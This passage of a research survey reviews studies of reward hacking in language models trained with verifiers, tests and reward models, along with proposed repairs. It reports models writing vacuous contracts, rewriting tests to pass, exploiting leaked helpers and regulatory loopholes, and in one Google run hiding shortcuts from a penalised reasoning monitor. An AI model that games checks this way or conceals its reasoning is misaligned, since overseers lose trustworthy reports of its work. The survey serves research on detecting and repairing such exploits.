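In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained a language model with the Dafny verifier as the source of reward. Each task gave the model an English description, a contract and an empty method to fill in. The tasks came from an existing Dafny translation of APPS, a collection of programming problems. Tan used 618 for training and held out 265.

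Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote eight programs for each training task, and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A program earned 1 if it compiled and passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. To block the most direct ways to cheat from the start, Tan also gave 0 to any program that altered the contract or contained a command such as "assume false", which makes the verifier accept whatever follows.

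The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 of the 500 training steps. Allowing for the partial credit, between 53 and 58 percent of the programs must have passed the verifier at that point.

Tan noticed the problem by reading the model's answers to five held-out tasks, which the software had logged at regular intervals. The answers that passed were often only a line or so long, and over time they settled into the same few templates. Tan's table of failure patterns has three entries:

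| Pattern | Weakness | What the model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial specification | The postcondition hardly restricts the result | Returned a constant or did nothing |
| Specification leakage | A helper function or predicate in the contract already encodes the answer | Called the helper or branched on the predicate |
| Optimising for the build | Code that compiles earns 0.1 even if it fails verification | Settled on templates that compile |

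In one task, about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the postcondition required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea(a, b). The task included this function and its formula, ab − a − b + 1, and the model returned the function's value.

The table gives no frequencies. Tan describes the inspection as diagnostic, and its five tasks are less than 2 percent of the held-out set, so it can't show how much of the improvement depended on weak contracts.

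The cowbell program is the more serious case because it gives wrong answers, whereas the farm program is always right. Calling the helper defeats the purpose of the exercise, which was to teach the model to write algorithms, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the area. A designer could forbid the call by marking the helper as "ghost", a Dafny keyword for definitions that only proofs may use. The model could then copy the formula into its own code, but a person would also write that for a task this simple.

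Tan also defines a "hack rate", the share of verified programs that altered the contract or used a forbidden command. Neither example would count towards it, because both programs left the contract intact and used no forbidden commands. A measure of tampering can therefore stay at zero even if a model repeatedly exploits weak contracts.

### Removing the weak tasks

In response, Tan filtered the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the wider benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and on how much of the solution the contract leaked. Tan kept 1,149 tasks, deliberately allowing some leakage. The filter kept 29 percent of the APPS tasks and 58 percent of the others, which fits the suspicion that the first experiment had used unusually poor contracts.

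When Tan trained the model again on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The new tasks were also harder and required a different output format, so the lower figures don't measure how much cheating the filter removed.

The filter also left the training algorithm with less to learn from. The algorithm compares the eight programs written for the same task, so it learns little when they all succeed or all fail. If each program passes with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

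1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

For p = 0.5 this is 99 percent, but for p = 0.01 it is 8 percent. Many of the easy successes had come from the weak contracts.

Tan then switched to a larger model, Qwen3-30B, and allowed it up to four attempts per task, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. A success on attempt t received a reward of 0.75^(t−1), and the penalty for tampering with the contract was now 0.5. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 percent to 31.1 percent by the end of training. Tan cautions that the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed at once. The error messages seem to have contributed little directly, because 87 of the 90 successes in the held-out logs came on the first attempt.

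### Letting the model write the contract

A model that writes the contract can weaken it without tampering with anything. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models finished Dafny code and trained them to add the contract and the loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. The first version of the reward gave credit for compiling and for passing the verifier.

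The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to write clauses that were true of any program. One model gave the constructor of a board game the postconditions "500 <= 5000" and "abc" == "abc", and another ended a clause with "or true".

Yan and colleagues added a third reward, the subset reward, which compares the generated contract with a reference contract for the same code. Write GEN for the generated contract and GT for the reference ("ground truth"). The model earns the subset reward if the verifier can prove both

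GT_pre ⇒ GEN_pre

and

GT_pre ⇒ (GEN_post ⇒ GT_post).

The first condition requires the generated contract to cover every input the reference covers, so its precondition must be the same or weaker. The second requires any result the contract permits on those inputs to satisfy the reference, so its postcondition must be the same or stronger. "Requires false" fails the first condition. "500 <= 5000", which is always true, fails the second unless the reference also allows any result.

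The table compares the two rewards on 512 held-out programs. It also shows how the models performed before reinforcement learning, when they had only learned to imitate examples.

| Model size | Training | Passed the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | Imitation only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| 3 billion | Verification reward | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 billion | With subset reward | 75.0% | 44.7% |
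| 14 billion | Imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | With subset reward | 85.9% | 55.3% |

For the larger model, the verification reward alone added 30 percentage points to the pass rate but only 3 to the share of strong contracts. The subset reward lowered the pass rate by about 7 points and raised the share of strong contracts by 18. Some weak contracts remained, partly because a contract that fails the comparison still earns the other two rewards.

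One of the paper's examples suggests that the comparison may have a gap. The code searches a grid for a princess, and the reference assumes that there is one and requires the result to be its position. The model trained with the subset reward wrote two postconditions: if both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no princess, and if neither is −1, the princess is at that position. Yan and colleagues call this strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, though, it places no condition on a result such as (−1, 3), which the reference rules out. They insert the comparison into the program before running the verifier, so the proof may have relied on the code as well as the contract.

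The quality of the reference matters more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, and the verifier checked only that they were consistent with the code, a check that the trivial contracts also passed. Newer models also write weak contracts. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests models on contracts for Rust programs, describes a problem in which the numbers in each pair must have no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that they not both be even, so its contract accepts the pair (3, 6). If such a contract became the reference, a model could earn the subset reward for repeating the mistake.

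### Testing a contract with wrong answers

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with tests. They call a contract sound if it permits everything the program does, and complete if it permits nothing else. The verifier proves only soundness. For a method that returns the largest number in a list, the postcondition "the result is at least as large as every element" is sound but incomplete, because it also permits the answer 100 for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

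To estimate completeness, the software builds "spectests" before training:

1. A language model proposes inputs for the method.
2. The software runs the method to get the real output for each input.
3. The language model proposes wrong outputs that a weak contract might let through, such as 14, the sum of the list above.
4. Each input paired with a wrong output becomes a test, and a good contract should reject it.

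A language model then looks for wrong outputs that might still pass, and the software adds more tests. This produced 54,284 tests for 4,663 programs, which comprise the training programs and a small validation set.

A generated contract scores 0.05 if the software can extract it, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it passes the verifier, and up to another 0.50 in proportion to the tests it rejects. It scores zero if it contains an "assume" statement, if the model edited the code, or if it includes an empty annotation such as "ensures true" or "requires false".

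Without the rule about empty annotations, "ensures true" would earn 0.50 for passing the verifier, while an ambitious contract that the verifier could not prove would earn only 0.20. Any empty clause that the rule fails to recognise would still earn the higher score. For example, a filter that looked only for particular phrases would miss "500 <= 5000", which is as empty as "true".

Huang and colleagues compared their reward with a version of Re:Form's reward on 232 longer programs held out from training. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the contracts rejected 18.2 percent of the wrong outputs before reinforcement learning, 17.6 percent after training with the Re:Form-style reward and 24.3 percent after training with the tests. Training with the tests nearly doubled the share of contracts that passed the verifier, but only to 10.4 percent.

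They also removed parts of the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The rejection rate was 22.2 percent with the full reward and 19.1 percent without the tests. When they kept the tests but removed the credit for passing the verifier, the rejection rate rose to 29.4 percent, while the share of provable contracts fell below its level before reinforcement learning. This is because a contract can reject more wrong outputs by also rejecting right ones, as "ensures false" does in the extreme case. Each half of the reward blocks an exploit that the other half allows. They did not remove the zero-reward rules, so the contribution of those rules is unknown.

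A weak reference contract can limit how strong a contract a model learns to write, as in the case of a method that searches a list for an item by name. The reference required only that if the method reports success, the item is in the list, so a method that always reported failure would satisfy it. The reference rejected two of the eight tests. The Re:Form-style model added that the method must report success if the first item matches. This made its contract stronger than the reference, which was enough for full credit, but the contract rejected only five tests. The model trained on the tests wrote the full condition, that the method reports success exactly when the item is in the list, and its contract rejected all eight.

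A contract that rejects every wrong output in the tests can still permit one that nobody thought of, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The method's own behaviour also determines which outputs count as wrong, so if the code has a bug, the model earns the most reward for a contract that describes the bug precisely.

### Checking a task before the agent starts

Tests can also contradict the task they are supposed to check. In one case, the task required a web application to keep a line of code that resets a user's session identifier, which defends against hijacked logins. Someone had altered a test so that it passed only if the line was missing. The agent deleted the line and reported that all tests passed.

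Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to prove that a task's description and tests conflict before any agent sees the task. One model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A second model translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the specification to the translated tests, and Lean then checks a proof that no program can satisfy both. If the models cannot make a faithful connection, the system returns "inconclusive".

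The main experiment used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, each with a test altered to contradict the task's description. A detected conflict is "certified" if Lean accepted a proof of it. The false alarms come from the same tasks with their original tests. The last row is a comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol read each task and its tests five times, and the majority verdict was used.

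| Model | Detected | Certified | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

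With the same model, SpecGuard detected slightly fewer conflicts than the judge but wrongly cleared far fewer tasks, because it left a third of all tasks undecided. Treating every undecided task as suspect would catch about 92 percent of the conflicts but would also hold back about 24 percent of the sound tasks. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard detected nine and certified eight of those, wrongly cleared one, and left twelve undecided.

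A certificate proves only that the two translations conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham report that a manual audit of 60 certificates found 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. In one spurious case, the altered test required an error message when a program saved a picture. The connecting code returned "fail" regardless of what the test required, so the proof Lean accepted had nothing to do with the test, although the verdict happened to be right. The tool meant to guard against bad tasks can therefore have the weak-contract problem itself.

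SpecGuard also checks for a different fault from the one Tan found. Like a realizability check, it detects requirements that cannot all be satisfied at once. A correct program satisfies both the cowbell contract and its description, so a tool that checks only for conflicts would not flag the contract.

### What the fixes take as given

Each fix in these cases changed the contract, the reward or the choice of tasks, and the verifier itself did not need repair. Each fix also relied on some other standard of correctness that was assumed to be right.

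| Fix | Additive? | What it takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Same elements" in the sorting contract | Yes, one new postcondition | The designer's idea of sorting |
| Tan's filter | No, it removed 1,185 tasks and repaired no contract | Scores from a language model |
| Subset reward | Yes, one new reward beside the old ones | A reference contract |
| SpecRL's reward | Partly: it replaced the reference with tests and added rules that cancel all reward | The existing code and a finite set of tests |
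| SpecGuard | It leaves the objective alone and flags the task | The English description |

The subset reward and SpecRL's tests are the strongest of the training fixes because they add information that the verifier did not have. That information can be incomplete in the same ways as the original contract, as the reference for the list search was. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates generated contracts for Rust programs, uses both a reference and a set of checked inputs and outputs. Using both may reveal a mistake in one of them, but not a mistake common to both.

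None of the four studies searched systematically for new exploits of its repaired objective. Tan read the logs of the later runs to find out how the model repaired failed proofs, not to look for exploits. Huang and colleagues extended their tests before training, not in response to what the trained model did. Biyani and Dvijotham's audit found faults in their certificates but did not involve an agent trying to evade the check.

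Yan and colleagues found two further problems. A model could score on their separate measure of how often it wrote novel postconditions by repeating its own precondition as a postcondition, so they changed the formula to exclude this. They had also added a bonus for varied output to keep the model exploring. With the bonus, about 80 percent of outputs continued past the end of a complete program, compared with about 1 percent before reinforcement learning.

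*When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) uses a more direct method. A model receives an English task and a deliberately weakened contract, and is prompted to write a short Rust expression that satisfies the contract but violates the task. For the cowbell problem, the expression "0" would do both. A designer could repeat this search after each patch to a contract.

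## Experiments that patch and retrain repeatedly

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) automates the whole loop of patching and retraining. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in which a language model earns points for proposing plans. When a plan exploits a loophole, the software writes a patch against it, adds the patch to the next prompt and continues training the model.

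### Regulations with their amendments removed

Liu and colleagues rebuilt 32 of the rule systems from real regulations, such as airline ticket conditions and the American law on generic drugs. They looked for loopholes that people had already exploited, removed the amendments that had closed them, and kept those amendments as an answer key. For another 20 systems, they invented institutions and planted loopholes in their rules. For the last 20, they moved the same loopholes to fictional worlds, such as a magical academy.

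Each round has four steps:

1. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the regulation, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, and writes six plans. The prompt asks for a high score and does not mention loopholes.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The first model never sees the list or the rules for consequences.
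3. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the round's plans. Training then makes the better plans more likely.
4. Gemini turns each successful exploit into a patch in plain English.

After ten rounds, recall, the share of historical amendments whose loopholes the plans had exploited, averaged 61.25 percent. Precision, the share of collected exploits that matched at least one amendment, was 90.85 percent. When Liu and colleagues sampled 60 plans at once from the untrained model, without patches, recall was 53.75 percent. Recall was 42.81 percent when they showed the untrained model the growing list of patches, so the patches alone do not explain the higher recall after ten rounds.

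Most of the recall came from the first exploit found in each system, before any patching. These first exploits matched 44.37 percent of the amendments, and all the later ones together added 17 percentage points. One exploit can match several amendments because it can combine several loopholes. In the airline system, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. One plan was to book a cheaper flight to a more distant city, with a connection at the real destination, and leave the airport at the connection. The plan included taking only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final city, and not linking a frequent-flyer account to such bookings. It matched nine of the ten amendments.

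The model may also have remembered some of the real reforms. In the fictional worlds, training with patches found 52.1 percent of the planted loopholes, while simple sampling found 60.6 percent. Liu and colleagues say training helped less there because each system's exploits cluster around a planted loophole, which a search can find early.

### Larger penalties

Liu and colleagues tested whether harsher penalties would stop the exploits by multiplying every negative amount in the scoring rules by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20. In a social media system, for example, the highest setting raised the penalty for a removed post from 10 points to 200, and for a suspended account from 100 to 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but recall stayed roughly flat across the 32 historical systems.

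A likely explanation is that a penalty lowers a plan's score only if the plan triggers the penalised event. A loophole that never gets a post removed therefore scores equally well at every penalty setting. The reward also depends on rank, so a larger penalty has little effect on training unless it changes the order of the plans. The patrolling robot with the dangling wire was different because its exploit risked triggering the event that the designer penalised.

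### From 10 rounds to 100

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems. The table counts rounds from 0.

| System | Distinct exploits | Patches | Round with best score | Plans that passed in last round | Amendments matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
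| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The best scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding new exploits, 219 in all. Later plans scored lower and often reused an old mechanism, reworded to fit the patches better. Liu and colleagues conclude that many patches addressed the visible expression that had earned the reward but left the mechanism in place.

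Suppose a card issuer earns late fees by making payments due on Sundays, when banks do not process them. If a patch bans only Sunday deadlines, the issuer can switch to public holidays. A patch that requires the issuer to accept payments until the next working day removes the mechanism that produces the fees. Armstrong's list of forbidden vase colours has the same fault as the ban on Sunday deadlines.

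Some of the patches addressed mechanisms. The first one in the drug-patent system closed a loophole that let a company repeatedly delay a generic competitor by 30 months, as Congress had done in 2003. The next ones limited payments to competitors for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed. This is a single case, and the model that wrote the patches may have been trained on accounts of this history.

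The zeros in the table are hard to interpret. If each round still had six plans, 17 percent is one plan, and zero means none of the six passed. The model may have run out of exploits, or it may have been unable to write any plan, honest or not, that obeyed dozens of patches. Liu and colleagues do not report whether an honest plan would still have passed. They say the loop does not converge to stability. The accumulating exploits support this for 100 rounds, but they cannot show that the loop would never end.

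The results also depend on language models at almost every step. Gemini simulates the consequences, writes the patches and matches exploits to amendments. Its matching agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, and people accepted its reading of the plans' actions about 90 percent of the time. In one error, it counted a plan that removed pre-ticked consent boxes as an exploit, although a real amendment required their removal. The paper describes no separate test during training for whether a high-scoring plan is an exploit or just a good plan.

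Liu and colleagues also checked whether the trained model was exploiting the simulator rather than the rules. They asked the policy model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it was right only 53.7 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the model was not exploiting the simulator, because a model can learn by trial and error without being able to predict the score. All the patches were in English, and the study did not test formal verification of the rules or review by human experts.

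### Learning a correction from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replace the written patch with a learned one. In their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, a designer supplies a flawed proxy reward, and the software adds a correction g:

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Here s is the state before an action, a is the action, and s′ is the state after it. In each round, the agent trains on the corrected reward. The software then collects k runs from the agent and k from a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. A labeller compares each of the agent's runs with each reference run, giving k² comparisons. The software fits a new g, a neural network, to all the comparisons so far. Each round replaces the previous correction but leaves the designer's original reward unchanged.

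The fit assumes that the labeller prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the runs' total discounted rewards. If the totals differ by 2, the labeller chooses the better run 88 percent of the time. Two further terms limit the correction, g. The first pushes g towards zero on both runs if the proxy already ranked them correctly. The second applies if the proxy ranked them wrongly, and pushes g towards zero on the better run, so that the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. This suits exploits, because the proxy typically gives them too much reward.

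The experiments used four environments from earlier research on reward hacking:

| Environment | Exploit of the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few expert demonstrations | 1,521 |
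| Motorway traffic | Blocks the on-ramp so that cars on the motorway keep moving fast | Imitates a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Tomato garden | Stands at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | Waters only some tomatoes | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction without their way of choosing comparisons, and keeping the agent close to the reference policy. After two rounds, their method outperformed every alternative in three environments and matched learning from scratch in the traffic task. No alternative overtook it within the budget.

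Learning the reward from scratch, one of the alternatives, produced a new exploit in the tomato garden. After about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function rewarded the agent for being in any cell with a tomato, so the agent stayed in one such cell. The true reward function rewarded only the first visit to each tomato.

A simulated labeller made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that enough expert labels would have been prohibitively expensive. Two rounds of the pandemic task need 12,482 comparisons, which would take a person about 208 hours at one minute each. The method also needs an informative proxy. With a random neural network as the proxy in the tomato garden, the repaired reward did not lead to near-optimal behaviour.

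### What "resolved" means

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent finds an optimal policy for each corrected reward.
- The labeller makes no mistakes and prefers the run with less regret, meaning the run that loses less value through poor choices.
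- The comparisons cover every run that either policy can produce, in every possible pair.
- The corrected reward agrees with every comparison so far.
- The two terms that limit the correction fade away over time.

The proof relies on the policy not having changed, which means the previous round already compared all of its runs with all of the reference's. Because the policy is optimal under the corrected reward, its runs have no regret under that reward and rank at least as high as every reference run. The corrected reward agrees with the labeller, who judges by the true reward. Each of the policy's runs is therefore at least as good as every reference run under the true reward, so the policy's average is at least as good as the reference's.

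The theorem does not show that the policy will ever stop changing. Its assumptions also differ from the experiments, where the labels contained errors and depended on total reward instead of regret, and training did not always find the best policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that once the policy stops changing, reward hacking is "resolved" in two specific senses. The first is unhackability as Skalse and colleagues define it, but applied only to the agent's policy and the reference policy. The second, from *Correlated Proxies*, requires only that the agent do no worse than the reference policy. Neither sense rules out further exploits.

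A small example in the paper shows the loop stopping too soon. An agent chooses once among four actions. The proxy reward is highest for action 1, but the reference policy takes action 3, which is better. After the labeller prefers action 3, the correction lowers the reward for action 1, and the agent switches to action 4. The labeller prefers action 4 to action 3, but action 4 already has the higher reward, so the reward does not change again and the agent never tries action 2, the best of the four.

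The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reference policy. In the experiments, the method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference, for which the theorem would guarantee only that the agent does no worse than random behaviour. The theorem therefore does not explain the good results. Performance can also deteriorate after a policy has settled, as it eventually did in the insulin task when agents trained on the repaired reward for much longer than in the repair rounds.

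### Penalising a known exploit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties in a setting where the true reward is easy to calculate. A model must combine all the numbers it is given with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, but it can also edit a second file that contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem. A model cheats if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

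Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96 percent of problems in the final evaluation, nearly always by rewriting the test to accept any answer.

They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so that a cheat received a reward of 1 − p. All three penalties reduced cheating to below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it more, while the share of problems solved honestly kept rising. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and cheating always passes the test, honesty has the higher expected reward only when q is greater than 1 − p. With a penalty of 0.25, an honest attempt must therefore have more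 than a 75 percent chance of success. On a problem that the model cannot solve, cheating still earns more reward than an honest attempt under every penalty tested.

Patching the prompt was less useful. Instructions not to modify the test also reduced cheating, but the share of honest solutions fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40 percent with the milder one. Removing the cheats from the initial training examples worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model honestly solved about 78 percent of the problems.

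The penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the share was 0.38 after training without a penalty and 0.15 after training with the largest one, but only 0.03 before any of this training. On harder problems from LeetCode, the largest penalty reduced the share from 0.14 to 0.03. The HumanEval cheats usually copied expected answers into the program, which the penalty did not target.

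The penalty formula refers to the true reward, but a designer could apply it without calculating that reward. In Countdown-Code, a wrong answer can pass the test only if the model edits something it should not, so software can detect cheating by comparing the files with the originals. This comparison would miss the HumanEval cheats, because a program with copied answers leaves the test file unchanged. Filtering the training examples requires checking the true answers, but only once, before training.

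A penalty can also teach a model to avoid the detector. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Language about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more common, so a designer who counted only the mentions would have thought the patch was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant.

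### Training the exploit finder and the detector together

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the detector also learns. The method applies to chatbots trained with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model stays fixed while two other models train against each other. The Hacker writes answers that get high rewards, and the Auditor is trained to recognise which are exploits. The Hacker is rewarded more if the Auditor classifies its answer as genuine, so training pushes it towards exploits that the Auditor does not yet recognise.

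The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations because the final score does not separate good answers from exploits. In a test with 500 of each, the reward model gave good answers an average score of 0.91 and exploits an average of 0.89. The Auditor's average probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits.

The software selects an answer as a training example of an exploit when the reward model scores it above the answer people preferred, but for reasons that do not resemble the model's usual internal difference between good and bad answers. It keeps up to 1,000 old exploits that are difficult for the Auditor, so that the Auditor does not forget them. After an initial period, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is fooling it.

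In the second stage, the Auditor stops learning and a new chatbot trains on the reward R × A^γ. Here R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the strictness. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4 percent. The formula requires positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

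Beigi and colleagues also tried the more conventional patch of retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's exploits. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Exploit | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives in when a user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Writes long answers (average tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
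| Games programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor worked better than the single retraining, and the chatbot did not become less useful. But it still gamed almost a fifth of the programming tasks. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor is more robust because it was trained against a Hacker that was trying to evade it. They did not train a new Hacker against the final system, so the experiment does not show how long the improvement lasts.

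Protection against one kind of exploit only partly extends to others. In a separate comparison, an Auditor trained on flattery reduced test gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on programming reduced it to 19.6 percent.

### Detection, generality and stopping

The four experiments that deliberately tested a repair differ in how they find exploits, what each patch covers and when they stop. The Google run is not in the table because its penalty on written reasoning was an accident.

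| Experiment | Who detects exploits | What a patch covers | Use of the true reward | When the loop stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | A language model that scores plans | One observed exploit, described in English | None in training; past amendments serve as an answer key | After 10 or 100 rounds |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A labeller who compares runs | Transitions that the network treats as similar | The simulated labeller uses it | When the comparison budget runs out; the theorem refers to an unchanged policy |
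| Khalifa and colleagues | A check for passed tests with wrong answers | Any cheating that the check detects | Used for the penalty, but a file comparison could replace it | After a fixed amount of training |
| Beigi and colleagues | A trained classifier | Answers that resemble known exploits inside the reward model | Used to confirm genuine examples and measure results | After a fixed amount of training |

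None of these experiments stopped because the researchers had shown that no exploits remained. Only Liu and colleagues added a separate patch after each exploit and recorded what the model found next. Khalifa and colleagues tested one penalty at a time, and Beigi and colleagues ran a long contest but applied its result only once.

Patches that covered more than one observed exploit did better than the narrow patches in SocioHack, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to generality. Results from within a single study are more informative. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept their rule for fitting the correction but changed how they chose which runs to compare, repairs took more comparisons in every environment except traffic. This suggests that which runs a labeller sees matters as well as the form of the patch.

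### Application to temporal-logic objectives

None of these experiments patched an LTL formula or a reward machine. SocioHack is the closest in form, because its patches accumulate like clauses joined with "and". But it lacks LTL's guarantee that a new clause never admits new behaviour, because a language model checks whether a plan obeys the patches, and different wording may change the result. A formula with exact semantics would prevent evasion through rewording, but not the fault that Liu and colleagues identified, because a designer can also write an exact formula about the wrong propositions. Their diagnosis therefore applies to LTL more readily than their exploit counts do.

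The correction g in Preference-Based Reward Repair depends on a single transition, so it cannot express "enter no room after an alarm" unless the state records the alarm. With a reward machine, a designer could let g also depend on the machine's state, and the method could learn a penalty for entering a room while an alarm is pending. But the patch would be a neural network added to the machine's rewards, so a designer could not read or check it as easily as a guard on one of the machine's transitions.

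The check in Countdown-Code is easy to translate into LTL. A labelling function could make the proposition *tampered* true whenever the model edits the test or the problem, and the patch would be "always not *tampered*". This clause would forbid tampering even on problems that the model cannot solve, whereas the penalties only made tampering less rewarding. Like the original check, the clause would miss copied answers.

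The Auditor is harder to adapt because an LTL formula has no internal activations to read. A detector would also need information beyond the trace to catch exploits that leave the same trace as an intended run. A designer could still train an exploit finder and a detector against each other, then turn what the detector has learned into new propositions.

For reward machines, the cart experiment by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues is a more direct precedent, but they patched only one failure and did not search for exploits of the patched objective. OfficeWorld would suit repeated patching and retraining because it is small enough for a program to calculate the best policy after each patch and check whether that policy is still an exploit.
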